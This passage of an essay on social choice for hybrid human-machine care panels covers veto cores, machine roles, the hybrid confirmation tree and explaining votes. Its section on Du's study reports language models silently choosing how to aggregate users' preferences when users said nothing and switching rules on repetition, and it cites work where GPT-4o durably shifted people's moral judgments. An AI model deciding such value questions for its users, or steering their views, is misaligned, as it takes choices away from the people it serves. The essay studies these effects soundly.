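*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can give minorities this kind of protection. Each person gives every option a utility and sets a personal cut-off for what is acceptable. The method then returns a set of options that society should consider acceptable, leaving the choice among them for later. The set can be any size and may be empty.

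Dong and colleagues propose three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or a decisively better option exists. Requiring half the people to accept an option deals only with the first reason. To cover the second as well, they define the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which allows a group *S* to block an option *c* if nobody in the group accepts *c* and

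|*S*| / *s* > 1 − *b*.

Here |*S*| is the size of the group, *s* is the number of people who accept *c*, and *b* is the share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to *c*. A small group can therefore block an option only if all its members rank it among the worst.

Suppose the hospital asks 100 people about the care panel's eight plans. Eighty accept surgery followed by unmonitored recovery at home. The other 20 live alone, and they all reject this plan and rank it last. Since they prefer seven of the eight plans to it, the right-hand side is 1 − 7/8 = 0.125. The left-hand side is 20/80 = 0.25, which is larger, so they can block the plan even though four in five people accept it. Blocking it would take at least 12 such objectors out of the 100. If all 20 instead ranked the plan second from last, above the same other plan, the right-hand side would rise to 0.25, equal to the left-hand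 side, and they could no longer block it.

Dong and colleagues prove that every option that survives this method has the support of at least half the people. They also prove that a minority of *k* people out of *n* can always exclude a share of the options equal to *k*/(*n* − *k*), so 20 people out of 100 can exclude a quarter of them. An alternative they call the Disapproval Veto Core gives minorities a strictly proportional veto, so the same 20 people could exclude a fifth of the options, but it guarantees no minimum level of support.

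The researchers tested these methods on five datasets, from political surveys to the Moral Machine. In one, called CoVal, people ranked four AI-generated responses to each ethical question and could mark any as unacceptable. Another used 301 people's priorities for allocating donated kidneys. The table shows how many cases in these two datasets had at least one option that survived despite failing a test. An option fails the support test if fewer than half the people accept it, and the minority test if the proportional veto would exclude it.

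| Method | Support: CoVal (319 cases) | Support: kidneys (60 cases) | Minority: CoVal | Minority: kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half must accept | 0 | 0 | 50 | 37 |
| Disapproval Veto Core | 52 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definitions and proofs, so the other numbers are more informative. In about one in six CoVal cases and most of the kidney cases, a simple majority test accepted an option that violated minority protection. This never happened with the Moral Machine data, so how often it happens depends on the population and the question.

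The third reason for exclusion seems better suited to choosing a plan than to drawing a moral boundary. If all 100 people accept monitored recovery on the ward, a single person's rejection makes monitored recovery at home unacceptable.

The minority veto also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the hospital adds eight absurd plans that everyone ranks below unmonitored recovery at home. The 20 objectors then prefer only seven of the 16 plans to unmonitored recovery, so they would need a ratio above 0.56 instead of 0.125. They lose their veto even though nobody has changed their mind. A fixed support threshold avoids this problem because it applies to each option separately. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, and they leave open how far their methods discourage lying.

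### Who chooses the rule for combining preferences

Once a group knows which options are acceptable, it still has to decide how to combine its members' preferences among them. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested whether language models leave this decision to their users. In each test, two users had rated five options. In one case, option C received ratings of 1 and 9, and option D received 4 from both. Adding the ratings favours C, which has the highest total, while protecting the less satisfied user favours D, which has the highest minimum. Choosing between these two rules is the same moral choice as choosing between weighted and fuzzy constraints.

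Du used 1,000 sets of randomly generated ratings and 1,000 sets of real film ratings. In 600 of each, the two rules led to different options. Three models received every set under three conditions, in which the user said nothing about who should choose the rule, kept the choice, or left it to the model. This produced 18,000 responses. The table shows the results for the sets where the rules led to different options.

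| Percentage of responses | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked one option when users said nothing | 93.3 | 97.9 | 96.1 |
| Picked one option when users kept the choice | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Picked one option when users left it to the model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Picked the highest total when users left it to the model (random ratings) | 79.2 | 52.8 | 81.0 |
| Picked the highest total when users left it to the model (film ratings) | 58.3 | 40.5 | 86.0 |

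When the users kept the choice, the models almost always explained which option each approach would favour and asked which approach to use. If both users had the same favourite, the models still recommended it in 82.8 to 100 per cent of cases, so they had not simply become reluctant to answer.

When Du told the models which rule to apply, they found the right option in all 1,500 trials, so the differences in the last two rows don't come from an inability to calculate. When the models made their own choices, repeating an identical request changed the selected option in 8 per cent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. A group that leaves the rule to a model therefore can't assume that the model will apply the same rule next time.

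The study covers only pairs of users with numerical ratings and a single exchange with the model, so larger groups that discuss their preferences might get different results. Still, it suggests that telling the model who may choose the rule is an easy precaution. A care panel should also choose its rule before the members submit their ballots. In Du's example, the user who gave option C a 9 would want to add the ratings, and the other user would want to protect the lowest rating. If they chose a rule after seeing the ratings, they would be arguing about C and D again.

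### Three separate powers

Setting the principles, setting the rule that combines preferences, and changing either later are separate powers. Collective consent concerns setting the principles, because it determines which options are acceptable without choosing among them. Du's study concerns setting the combining rule. Even if the users agree that all five options are acceptable, whoever chooses whether to combine their preferences by the total or the minimum can decide the result.

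On the care panel, the law and a hospital ethics committee that includes patients could set the principles, and the panel's members could agree on a voting rule at the start of the year. But this division would achieve little if the panel could change the principles whenever it liked, because members could suspend any rule they wanted to break. The three hurried members who want unmonitored recovery could repeal the safety rule by three votes to none, choose the forbidden plan, and restore the rule the next morning.

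### Changing a protection

Principles still have to change as equipment improves or people discover that a rule does harm. A system that learns from the public might change them without anyone deciding to. If the hospital kept adding new survey answers to an average, a shift in public opinion could gradually weaken a protection. The hospital should therefore keep its current weights fixed until somebody has compared them with the newly learned ones and approved the change.

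To stop the panel from suspending its rule for one patient, the hospital can apply changes only to future cases and have a different body revise the rule. That body can meet on fixed dates, when its members are less likely to have a particular patient in mind.

It can also require more than a simple majority. Dong and colleagues do not apply their method to revising rules, but it gives a clear result when the only two options are keeping a protection and repealing it. Everyone who rejects repeal prefers one of the two options to it, so *b* is one half. Out of 100 people, *k* objectors can then block repeal if *k*/(100 − *k*) is more than one half. That takes 34 people, so repeal in effect needs a two-thirds majority. The method may reject both options, for example if 60 people reject the protection and the other 40 reject repeal, so the hospital also needs a default. The safer one is to keep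 the protection in force.

Even this requirement doesn't protect a very small group. If only ten of the 100 people live alone, the other 90 can repeal a rule that matters mainly to those ten. The hospital could require the consent of their representatives, or the protection could be in a law that the hospital can't change. But both solutions make a bad rule as hard to remove as a good one. A rule that kept every surgical patient on the ward might survive for years because a third of the voters were overcautious. An expiry date would remove such a rule automatically, but it would also let a majority end a useful protection by waiting.

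Urgent cases need a different procedure, since a patient whose monitor breaks at midnight can't wait for the annual review. If the patient agrees, someone outside the panel, such as an on-call ethics officer, could grant an exception for that patient without changing the rule. The officer would record the reason. If the same exception kept recurring, the reviewers would have evidence that the rule needed to change.

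## What role and how much weight the machine should have

The care panel gives its machine one vote out of three. The clinician and the patient's representative agree that the patient should recover at home, but they disagree on treatment and on monitoring. The machine breaks both ties by voting for surgery and against monitoring, so the panel adopts surgery with unmonitored recovery at home, which its rule forbids.

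This gives the machine the same power as each of the two people. Any of the three members could change the result on two features by switching their vote, and each is outvoted on the third. But the hospital still needs a reason to give a machine as much power as a clinician or the person who speaks for the patient, and it could choose other roles for the machine instead of a vote.

### Four possible roles

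| Role | What the machine decides on the care panel | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | nothing formally, since the two people must settle treatment and monitoring themselves | people follow bad advice or ignore good advice |
| Voter | every feature on which the two people disagree | its votes combine with theirs into a plan nobody wanted |
| Tie-breaker | which of the two people's plans wins | it decides the most contested cases, where it may be least reliable |
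| Holder of a safety veto | which plans the people may not choose | it blocks safe plans, or clears an unsafe one that people then stop checking |

On a yes-or-no question, giving a machine a vote can have the same effect as making it the tie-breaker. When an even number of people vote, the machine's vote changes the result only if they split evenly. An odd number of people can't tie, so a tie-breaker is never needed, but a machine with a vote can turn a two-to-one majority into a tie.

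The difference matters more when the panel compares whole plans. If the machine votes, it adds a third plan and the panel ties three ways. If it only breaks ties, it must choose between the clinician's plan and the representative's. Both of those plans obey the safety rule, so this procedure can't produce the forbidden plan. It also ensures that a person proposed the winning plan.

A machine that advises a panel but has no vote can still change what the panel's members want. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, set up to reason either from moral rules or from the best overall consequences. Participants' judgments shifted towards the principles of the version they had talked to. Two weeks later, with no further conversation, the two groups still differed by 0.53 standard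 deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.73 in their leaning towards consequences. Few hospital advisers would be this one-sided, and few panels work through 20 dilemmas in a row, so the effect on a real panel may be smaller.

Giving the machine a veto makes the whole group more cautious, because a veto can only remove plans. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) models how approval rules change an organisation's choices. If two members each independently approve half of all projects, the group accepts 25 per cent when both must approve and 75 per cent when one approval is enough. Under unanimity, the group chooses roughly as if it valued each option the way its least enthusiastic member does, much as a plan under fuzzy constraints is rated by its worst score. The model is about people in firms, but the arithmetic is the same if one member is a machine.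 A panel can limit this effect by allowing vetoes only for breaches of written safety rules and requiring the machine to name the rule that a plan breaks.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a procedure that gives the machine a vote but uses a second person only when necessary:

1. A person and a machine judge the case independently.
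2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Let *p*ₕ be the probability that a person is right and *p*ₘ the probability that the machine is right. If all errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

*p*ₕ*p*ₘ + *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₘ)*p*ₕ + (1 − *p*ₕ)*p*ₘ*p*ₕ.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The second term covers cases where the machine is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. The third term covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the machine. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the machine 80 per cent, the terms are 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, which add up to 82.6 per cent. The first person and the machine disagree in 38 per cent of cases, so the tree needs 1.38 people on average.

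| Procedure | Accuracy | People needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 70 per cent | 1 |
| Majority of three people | 78.4 per cent | 2.42 |
| Machine alone | 80 per cent | 0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6 per cent | 1.38 |

The majority vote needs fewer than three people on average because the third judges only if the first two disagree.

The tree departs from the machine's answer only when both people reject it, so it improves on the machine only if two people who agree are more reliable than the machine. A person who is right 70 per cent of the time has odds of 7 to 3 of being right. For two such people who agree, the odds multiply to 49 to 9, or a probability of about 84 per cent. The tree would therefore improve the accuracy of a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time, but would lower that of a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time to 86.8 per cent.

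If accuracy is all that matters, the same odds determine how much weight the machine should have. A machine that is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1, which are higher than the 5.4 to 1 for two people who agree but lower than the 12.7 to 1 for three. The most accurate rule would therefore let this machine overrule two people but not three.

### Real data and shared errors

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on judgments from their own models or ones that people and machines had made separately in earlier studies. They combined the judgments afterwards, without any group meeting to decide, and compared the tree with a majority vote of three people.

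| Task | Cases | People | Gain over the majority, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images from a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, images from other cameras | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Detecting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Predicting criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| Political forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| Political forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

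The tree also used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, even for criminal rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than the people.

This is partly because people tend to make the same mistakes, so a second person is less likely to catch the first one's error. In five of the six datasets, people's answers correlated more strongly with other people's than with the machine's. In the example above, suppose that the other people copy the first person's answer half the time and otherwise judge independently. The tree's accuracy falls from 82.6 to 76.3 per cent, below the machine's 80, and the majority of three people is less accurate still, at 72.1 per cent. If the machine also copied the first person half the time, while still being right in 80 per cent of cases overall, the tree's accuracy would fall further,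 to 74.2 per cent. That is still better than the majority of three people, but by a smaller margin.

A hospital might still prefer the tree to the machine alone, because people can notice a failure that the test cases didn't include. The tree also lets the hospital choose which kind of error to avoid. Suppose the machine raises an alarm when its estimate of a plan's danger passes a threshold. At the lowest threshold, it raises an alarm about every plan, and a plan goes ahead only if both people consider it safe. At the highest threshold, it never raises an alarm, and both people must object to stop a plan. Thresholds in between give the machine some power to protect patients, but no veto.

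### When a group beats its best member

Studies of other kinds of teamwork have found similar results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

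AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so it probably contains errors. However, their conventional 2024 analysis found the same pattern, with figures of 0.64 and −0.23, in almost entirely different studies of mostly older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the earlier analysis, the combination beat its best member by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. As machines improve, the AI will be the better partner in more tasks.

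These are averages over very different experiments, and some groups do beat their best member. The mixed groups in the diagnostic study by Zöller and colleagues did, partly because people and machines made different mistakes. A machine's confidence can also help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People who worked with the systems that did this better were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgment. On a care panel, the machine could abstain when its confidence is low, provided that low confidence signals a likely error.

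Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. They caution that other features of those experiments could explain this, but a care panel has another reason to divide the work.

### Questions without a correct answer

All the figures so far depend on someone being able to check the answer, as a laboratory can check whether a mole was cancerous. No test can establish whether a patient's privacy is worth a slightly higher risk of an unnoticed complication. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) points out that many of the value dilemmas language models face have no established ground truth, even after centuries of moral philosophy. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) likewise treats moral dilemmas as questions that rarely have a single correct answer, and compares the spread of human judgments with that of the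 models' judgments.

If a moral dispute has no correct answer, it is meaningless to say the machine is "right 80 per cent of the time", and the odds that it is right can't justify giving it any particular weight. People who think moral questions do have correct answers would still need a way to score the machine that doesn't assume the view in dispute.

A machine's overall rate of agreement with people can mislead when the machine serves as a tie-breaker, because a tie-breaker is used only in contested cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) finds that models may appear aligned with people in clear cases of allocating scarce resources but diverge sharply from them in contested ones. Suppose that 80 per cent of a hospital's cases are clear, and that the machine matches most people's judgment in 95 per cent of those but in only 55 per cent of the contested ones. Its overall rate of agreement would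 be 87 per cent, but the relevant rate for a tie-breaker would be 55 per cent.

The panel can therefore give the machine weight on factual questions and keep the moral ones for people. The machine could estimate how likely this patient is to deteriorate unnoticed at home, and the panel would weight that estimate according to the machine's record. The clinician and the representative would then decide whether the risk is acceptable. The division is imperfect, because somebody has to decide what counts as deterioration, but it ties the machine's weight to something the hospital can test.

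### When machines become a large share of the group

Several machines in a larger group may affect its decisions even without a formal vote. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied this with a description game. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds. In every round, the software paired members at random and showed everyone the same abstract shape, a tangram. Each member wrote one sentence describing it, then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Human players earned more for higher scores. They knew a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents were in the group.

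The researchers measured consensus by the average similarity of the members' descriptions in the last round, where 1 would mean complete similarity.

| Machines among the 24 members | Share | Strength of consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 per cent | 0.695 |
| 3 | 12.5 per cent | about 0.75 |
| 8 | 33.3 per cent | 0.534 |
| 12 | 50 per cent | about 0.59 |
| 18 | 75 per cent | 0.725 |

A few machines raised consensus by 8 per cent over the all-human group. Consensus fell by 23.1 per cent when machines made up a third of the group and by 14.5 per cent when they made up half. At three-quarters, it recovered, but on different descriptions. People and machines settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three machines, and on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. From a share of one third upwards, people moved further towards the machines' initial descriptions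 than the machines moved towards theirs.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Judging by the participant counts, each share of machines was tested in one session, so an unusual group could account for some of the differences, and the group with 18 machines contained only six people. The drop in consensus also depended on the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the eight machines in the one-third group with a smaller version of the same model, consensus was 0.725 instead of 0.534.

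A group can also reach high similarity without consensus, in the sense of an outcome that every member accepts. People in the group with 18 machines adopted the common wording without much liking it, and they agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three machines did.

### Why similar machines act as a bloc

The agents in the game all ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were much more alike than the people's. They also changed their wording less from round to round. A person in the group with 18 machines had a machine partner about 78 per cent of the time and kept reading variations of the same sentence. Matching that sentence was the easiest way to earn points, so the machines pulled the group in one direction without any plan or private communication.

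Copies of one model can dominate a vote without making it more accurate. Five independent judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach a correct majority 94 per cent of the time. Five copies that always make the same errors are right 80 per cent of the time, the same as one copy, but they would outvote four people on every decision. A panel should therefore count copies of a model as one member, and should check whether different models share errors before giving each a vote.

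The game does not show that machines would shift a group's moral decisions in the same way. Players had no moral objection to calling a shape a rabbit or a triangle, neither name would hurt anyone, and the rules paid them to match their partners. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the game leaves out emotional investment and differences in power. A representative who thinks a monitor violates the patient's dignity has a reason to hold out that no player had. However, the participants in Lyu and colleagues' study also had moral convictions, and conversation with a single machine shifted them. Finding out which effect is stronger would require an experiment with real moral disputes and groups with different proportions of machines.

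### Moral judgment in groups of language models

Two studies from 2025 examined moral discussion among language models, with no humans taking part. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 contested everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Pairs of models had up to four rounds to agree on one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was.

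When both models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately in 53 to 66 per cent of cases. When they disagreed, the outcome depended largely on which model was less likely to change its verdict. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1 per cent of its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which changed its own in 28.2 per cent. In debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 0.6 and 41.2 per cent. Since GPT-4.1 usually found the writer not at fault, its pairs tended to move towards that verdict. This gave GPT-4.1 more influence than an equal partner should have, because keeping to a verdict is not evidence of better moral judgment.

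The procedure mattered as much as the choice of model. When the models answered in turn and could read the earlier verdicts, GPT-4.1 conformed heavily, and its verdicts depended strongly on the speaking order. A care panel can avoid this by having every member, human or machine, submit a judgment before seeing anyone else's, as the hybrid confirmation tree does.

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested whether a model judges moral dilemmas differently in a group of its own copies. Six models rated the acceptability of an action from 1 to 7, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion in groups of two or three. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to save several, the odds of a higher acceptability rating were about 1.8 times as great in groups as alone. When the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch, discussion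 made no significant difference.

Human groups show a similar shift, which earlier research attributes to greater attention to consequences. In the models, Keshmirian and colleagues found either less sensitivity to moral rules or more equal concern for strangers and friends. Whether the groups' judgments were worse is a moral question. But if a hospital tests one copy of a model and then has three copies confer, it has not tested the group that will make the decision. Newer models may behave differently, so the hospital would have to test groups of the models it uses.

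### Who answers for the decision

Berger and colleagues argue that the confirmation tree guarantees accountability because at least one person approves every final decision. This is true of a single yes-or-no question, but it can fail when a panel votes on several features. In the forbidden plan, a person voted for each part, but no person approved the whole. If the patient came to harm, the clinician could point out that they had voted for monitoring, and the representative that they had voted against surgery. The machine can't be held accountable, so only the hospital remains, since it adopted the voting procedure and gave the machine its vote.

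The panel can close this gap by naming one person who must read the complete plan and either approve it or send it back. This person needs enough time and information to refuse. Otherwise their signature would protect nobody, and they would take the blame for decisions they had no real chance to change.

European law will require something similar. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical ones. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use and can prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

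- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system

Article 14 does not mention votes on panels, but it is hard to see how the clinician and the representative could override the machine's output if they can't set its vote aside. If they can set it aside, the machine is closer to an adviser. A binding safety veto raises the same difficulty, which is a reason to let a named person lift it and record why. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The confirmation tree would not meet that standard, because it stops after one person agrees with the machine.

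These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as systems that help decide who receives public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A diagnostic machine that counts as a medical device would probably belong to the second group, so a hospital that gives one a vote before August 2028 has to set its own rules for oversight.

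## Explaining a joint decision in terms people understand

Suppose a patient goes home after surgery with a monitor, then learns that two of the care panel's three members voted against monitoring. If the patient asks why they have to wear it, they might want to know why the members voted as they did, why a safety rule applied in this case, or why the panel's procedure led to monitoring despite those votes.

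The votes need explaining because a reader could easily think those two members wanted a surgical patient at home without a monitor, and neither did. The patient can dispute the facts that made the rule apply without disputing the rule itself. But the votes and the rule don't fully explain the plan, which also depended on the order of voting.

### Does a machine need explicit principles to explain itself?

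Current language models explain their choices fluently without a separate component for ethics. One program can also explain a result that another program, or a group of people, produced. Both facts contradict Greene and colleagues' claim, taken literally, that a machine can't explain itself without an internal representation of its principles.

The claim is more plausible if it refers to faithful explanations in moral terms. Suppose a machine's explanation for rejecting a plan is that the plan would leave the patient alone. This explanation is faithful only if that concern affected the choice, so something inside the machine must represent the concern. A trained network may have learned it from examples, without a written rule. A written rule doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a machine could store the rule and still choose by price. But it makes faithfulness much easier to check, because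 an engineer can see whether the program applied the rule.

GenEth, a system mentioned by Liao and colleagues, uses machine learning and input from professional ethicists to form a principle for comparing actions. It explains a decision by showing how it compared two options and which ethical features each had. This partly addresses Loreggia and colleagues' concern that a machine with learned ethics could not explain why it judged one action "more ethical" than another.

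### Reading an explanation off the rules

If a member follows written constraints, a program can find which constraints excluded an option. For example, the patient's allergy to the drug and a full ward left only surgery at home with monitoring. To explain why the monitor was needed, the program adds the constraint "no monitor" and looks for a smallest set of existing constraints that can't all be met along with it. This set contains the allergy, the lack of a bed and the safety rule. Removing any one of them would have let the patient avoid the monitor.

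That answer may still contain more than the patient wants to know. Liao and colleagues, citing the computer scientist Tim Miller, note that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. The best answer to such a contrastive question depends on the alternative the person has in mind:

| "Why do I have surgery and a monitor at home, rather than …" | What excluded the alternative |
|---|---|
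| "surgery and recovery at home without a monitor?" | the safety rule |
| "surgery and a bed on the ward without a monitor?" | no free bed |
| "the drug at home without a monitor?" | the allergy |

A patient who wanted the ward needs to know that no bed was available, because the safety rule alone tells them nothing useful. They may then ask why the hospital didn't free one. Explanations are often part of a conversation like this, as Liao and colleagues also point out.

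A machine that compares arguments can explain a decision by showing which arguments defeated which. When the smart home in Liao and colleagues' example calls the police, it can explain to the teenager that the sensor evidence defeats the claim of medical use and that nothing attacks that evidence.

The explanation for rejecting the parents' argument is weaker because it is circular. The program rejects their argument because it accepts the legal one, but it can accept the legal one only by rejecting theirs. The ranking of the values and the principle for comparing sets of values determined the outcome. Liao and colleagues include the choice between the sets in their explanation and recommend showing the sets that were not chosen. This is the most important part for the parents because it shows them which ranking led to the decision against them.

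Liao and colleagues also argue that a formal proof may satisfy a regulator but does not explain a decision to ordinary people. They cite the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people affected by automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It is less clear whether this right covers a panel on which two people also vote, but the patient needs an explanation just as much.

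### Justifying a result from principles of fair voting

Publishing the ballots and the calculation lets people check that a group applied its voting rule correctly. But *Explainable Voting* (Peters, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) points out that this gives them little reason to think the result was a good one. *Arguing about Voting Rules* (Cailloux and Endriss, 2016) suggests deriving the result from properties of a fair vote, called axioms, that the listener accepts. In the paper's imagined dialogue, a system asks the user to agree to one small step at a time.

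Suppose the panel is choosing among three permitted plans for another patient: the ward, monitored recovery at home, and the drug. The clinician and the machine rank the plans in that order, and the representative ranks them in reverse. Under the Borda rule, the ward wins with 4 points, against 3 for monitored recovery at home and 2 for the drug. The representative objects that monitored recovery at home should win, because nobody ranks it last. The panel can reply with a version of Cailloux and Endriss's argument:

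1. If only the clinician voted, the ward should win, because it is the only voter's first choice.
2. If only the machine and the representative voted, all three plans should tie, because their rankings are exact opposites.
3. If two separate groups of voters have winners in common, those common winners should win when the groups vote together. The ward is the only plan that wins in both of the smaller votes, so it should win the full vote.

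Theorists call the three axioms faithfulness, cancellation and reinforcement. None involves points, so the representative doesn't have to accept the Borda rule in advance. But the representative may well reject the second step. The machine and the representative both rank monitored recovery at home second, so they could settle on it as a compromise instead of treating all three plans as equally good. Cailloux and Endriss allow for such disagreement. Their system could search for another argument for the ward, or for one that supports a different winner.

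An axiom may also sound convincing until people see what it requires in a particular case. Under the Condorcet principle, an option should win if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Cailloux and Endriss discuss an example with 101 voters and nine options in which one option beats each of the others by 51 votes to 50. Nobody ranks it first, and 19 voters rank it last. Another option is the first choice of 50 voters, and nobody ranks it below fifth. Many people would prefer that option to win, even if they had accepted the principle when they first heard it.

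### Finding justifications automatically

*Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) extended the approach beyond the Borda rule. It defines a justification as a set of principles plus an explanation that applies them to the ballots. The explanation must show that the principles require the result, with no unnecessary steps, and at least one voting rule must satisfy all the principles.

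Their program assumes that the group chose some other result and looks for a smallest set of applications of the axioms that contradicts this. The explanation of the patient's monitor used the same method. The program must also consider hypothetical elections in which only some members vote, as in the argument for the ward. With three voters and three options there are 342 possible elections, and a fourth option raises the number to 15,624. Even with three options, finding all the smallest justifications for one result took 5 to 30 minutes. In *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022) present a faster method that they describe as efficient enough for practical use.

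Boixel and Endriss tested seven axioms on all 216 ways in which three voters can rank three options. In 204 cases, one option beat each of the others by a majority. The Condorcet principle, one of the seven axioms, justifies that winner in a single step, but some people find it unconvincing. The other six axioms justified the same winner in 168 of those 204 cases.

In the remaining 12 cases, the majorities form a cycle, and the program could justify only a three-way tie, using the axioms that voters should be treated equally and that options should be too. The care panel has this problem if each member ranks their own plan first and the majorities form a cycle. These axioms then can't justify choosing the clinician's plan, with its monitor, over the other two, so something else, such as the order of voting, must account for the choice.

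Boixel and Endriss prove that one set of principles can never justify two different results for the same ballots, because some voting rule satisfies every principle in the set and gives only one result. But different sets can justify different results, so a chair could pick a winner first and then search for principles that support it. Such an argument may be valid, but it doesn't give the chair's real reason for picking that winner. The panel can prevent this by agreeing on its principles before anyone votes.

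### How long the explanation has to be

Peters and colleagues prove that such an argument can always explain a Borda result among *m* options in at most a constant multiple of *m*² steps. For almost every large set of ballots, any explanation based on the same axioms needs at least some fixed fraction of *m*² steps. Intuitively, this is because the Borda result depends on the margin between every pair of options, and the argument has to account for all those margins. There are 28 pairs among eight care plans and 44,850 among 300 food pantries.

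The number of voters matters much less. Peters and colleagues need only three short stages to explain an election with eight voters and four options. Their explanation of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which had more than 3,000 voters, is barely longer. But they consider the method unworkable for the food charity's virtual democracy, which uses the Borda rule to choose among hundreds of organisations.

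Plurality and approval voting need explanations whose length grows at least in proportion to *m*, the number of options, which may be manageable even with hundreds of options. Plurality, however, ignores everything below each voter's first choice. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, a 2023 study of votes on public spending, notes that organisers may hesitate to use a rule that is harder to explain than the simplest one. A group may therefore have to choose between a rule that uses more information and one that its members can follow.

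An explanation can be shorter if the listener already accepts the voting rule. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the result whatever the other facts are. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of facts that, if changed, could produce a different result. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024) applies these ideas to voting, and *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) gives efficient ways to find the smallest supporting sets for several rules, including Borda and Copeland.

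For the patient with the monitor, the panel voted on treatment, then place, then monitoring. Given that order and the safety rule, two votes for surgery and two for home guaranteed that the patient would get a monitor. This explanation leaves out the votes on monitoring because the patient would have been given the monitor even if all three members had voted against it. The patient would have avoided the monitor if one of the two members who voted for surgery had chosen the drug, or if one of the two who voted for home had chosen the ward.

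### Do explanations make people accept the result?

*Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) tested this with 465 people. Each participant played one of 29 voters who ranked three cereal brands. The researchers assigned the rankings and paid a bonus that depended on how high the winner was in the participant's ranking. The winner was never the participant's first choice. Participants rated their satisfaction with the result and their acceptance of it from 1 to 5, and they could name a different brand they thought should have won.

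Some participants saw reasons that other people had written and voted for. Others saw reasons that a program had generated from six measures, such as first-place votes, last-place votes and the Borda score. The program chose measures on which no other brand beat the winner, and listed them in order of the winner's lead, largest first.

Explanations increased satisfaction and acceptance when the winner was the participant's least preferred brand. The program's explanations did about as well as the human ones on both ratings and were better at reducing the belief that another brand should have won. This is encouraging for hospitals, since the people who most need an explanation are those who got what they least wanted. But the participants had only a small bonus for a brand of cereal at stake, which is much less than patients have at stake in their own treatment.

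The design also shows why acceptance is a weak test of an explanation, since an explanation can make people more satisfied without being faithful to how the decision was made. The researchers used two sets of ballots twice, with a different winner each time. One winner had the most first-place votes, and the other led on the remaining five measures. The program could offer reasons for both because it left out every measure on which the winner was behind. Participants never learned which voting rule had produced the winner, so they could not tell whether the reasons they read had anything to do with that rule.

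It is also uncertain how many people would find the axioms themselves convincing. According to the published NeurIPS review of *Explainable Voting* (Peters and colleagues, 2020), the reviewers discussed at length the axioms' appeal and the work's relevance to explainable AI.

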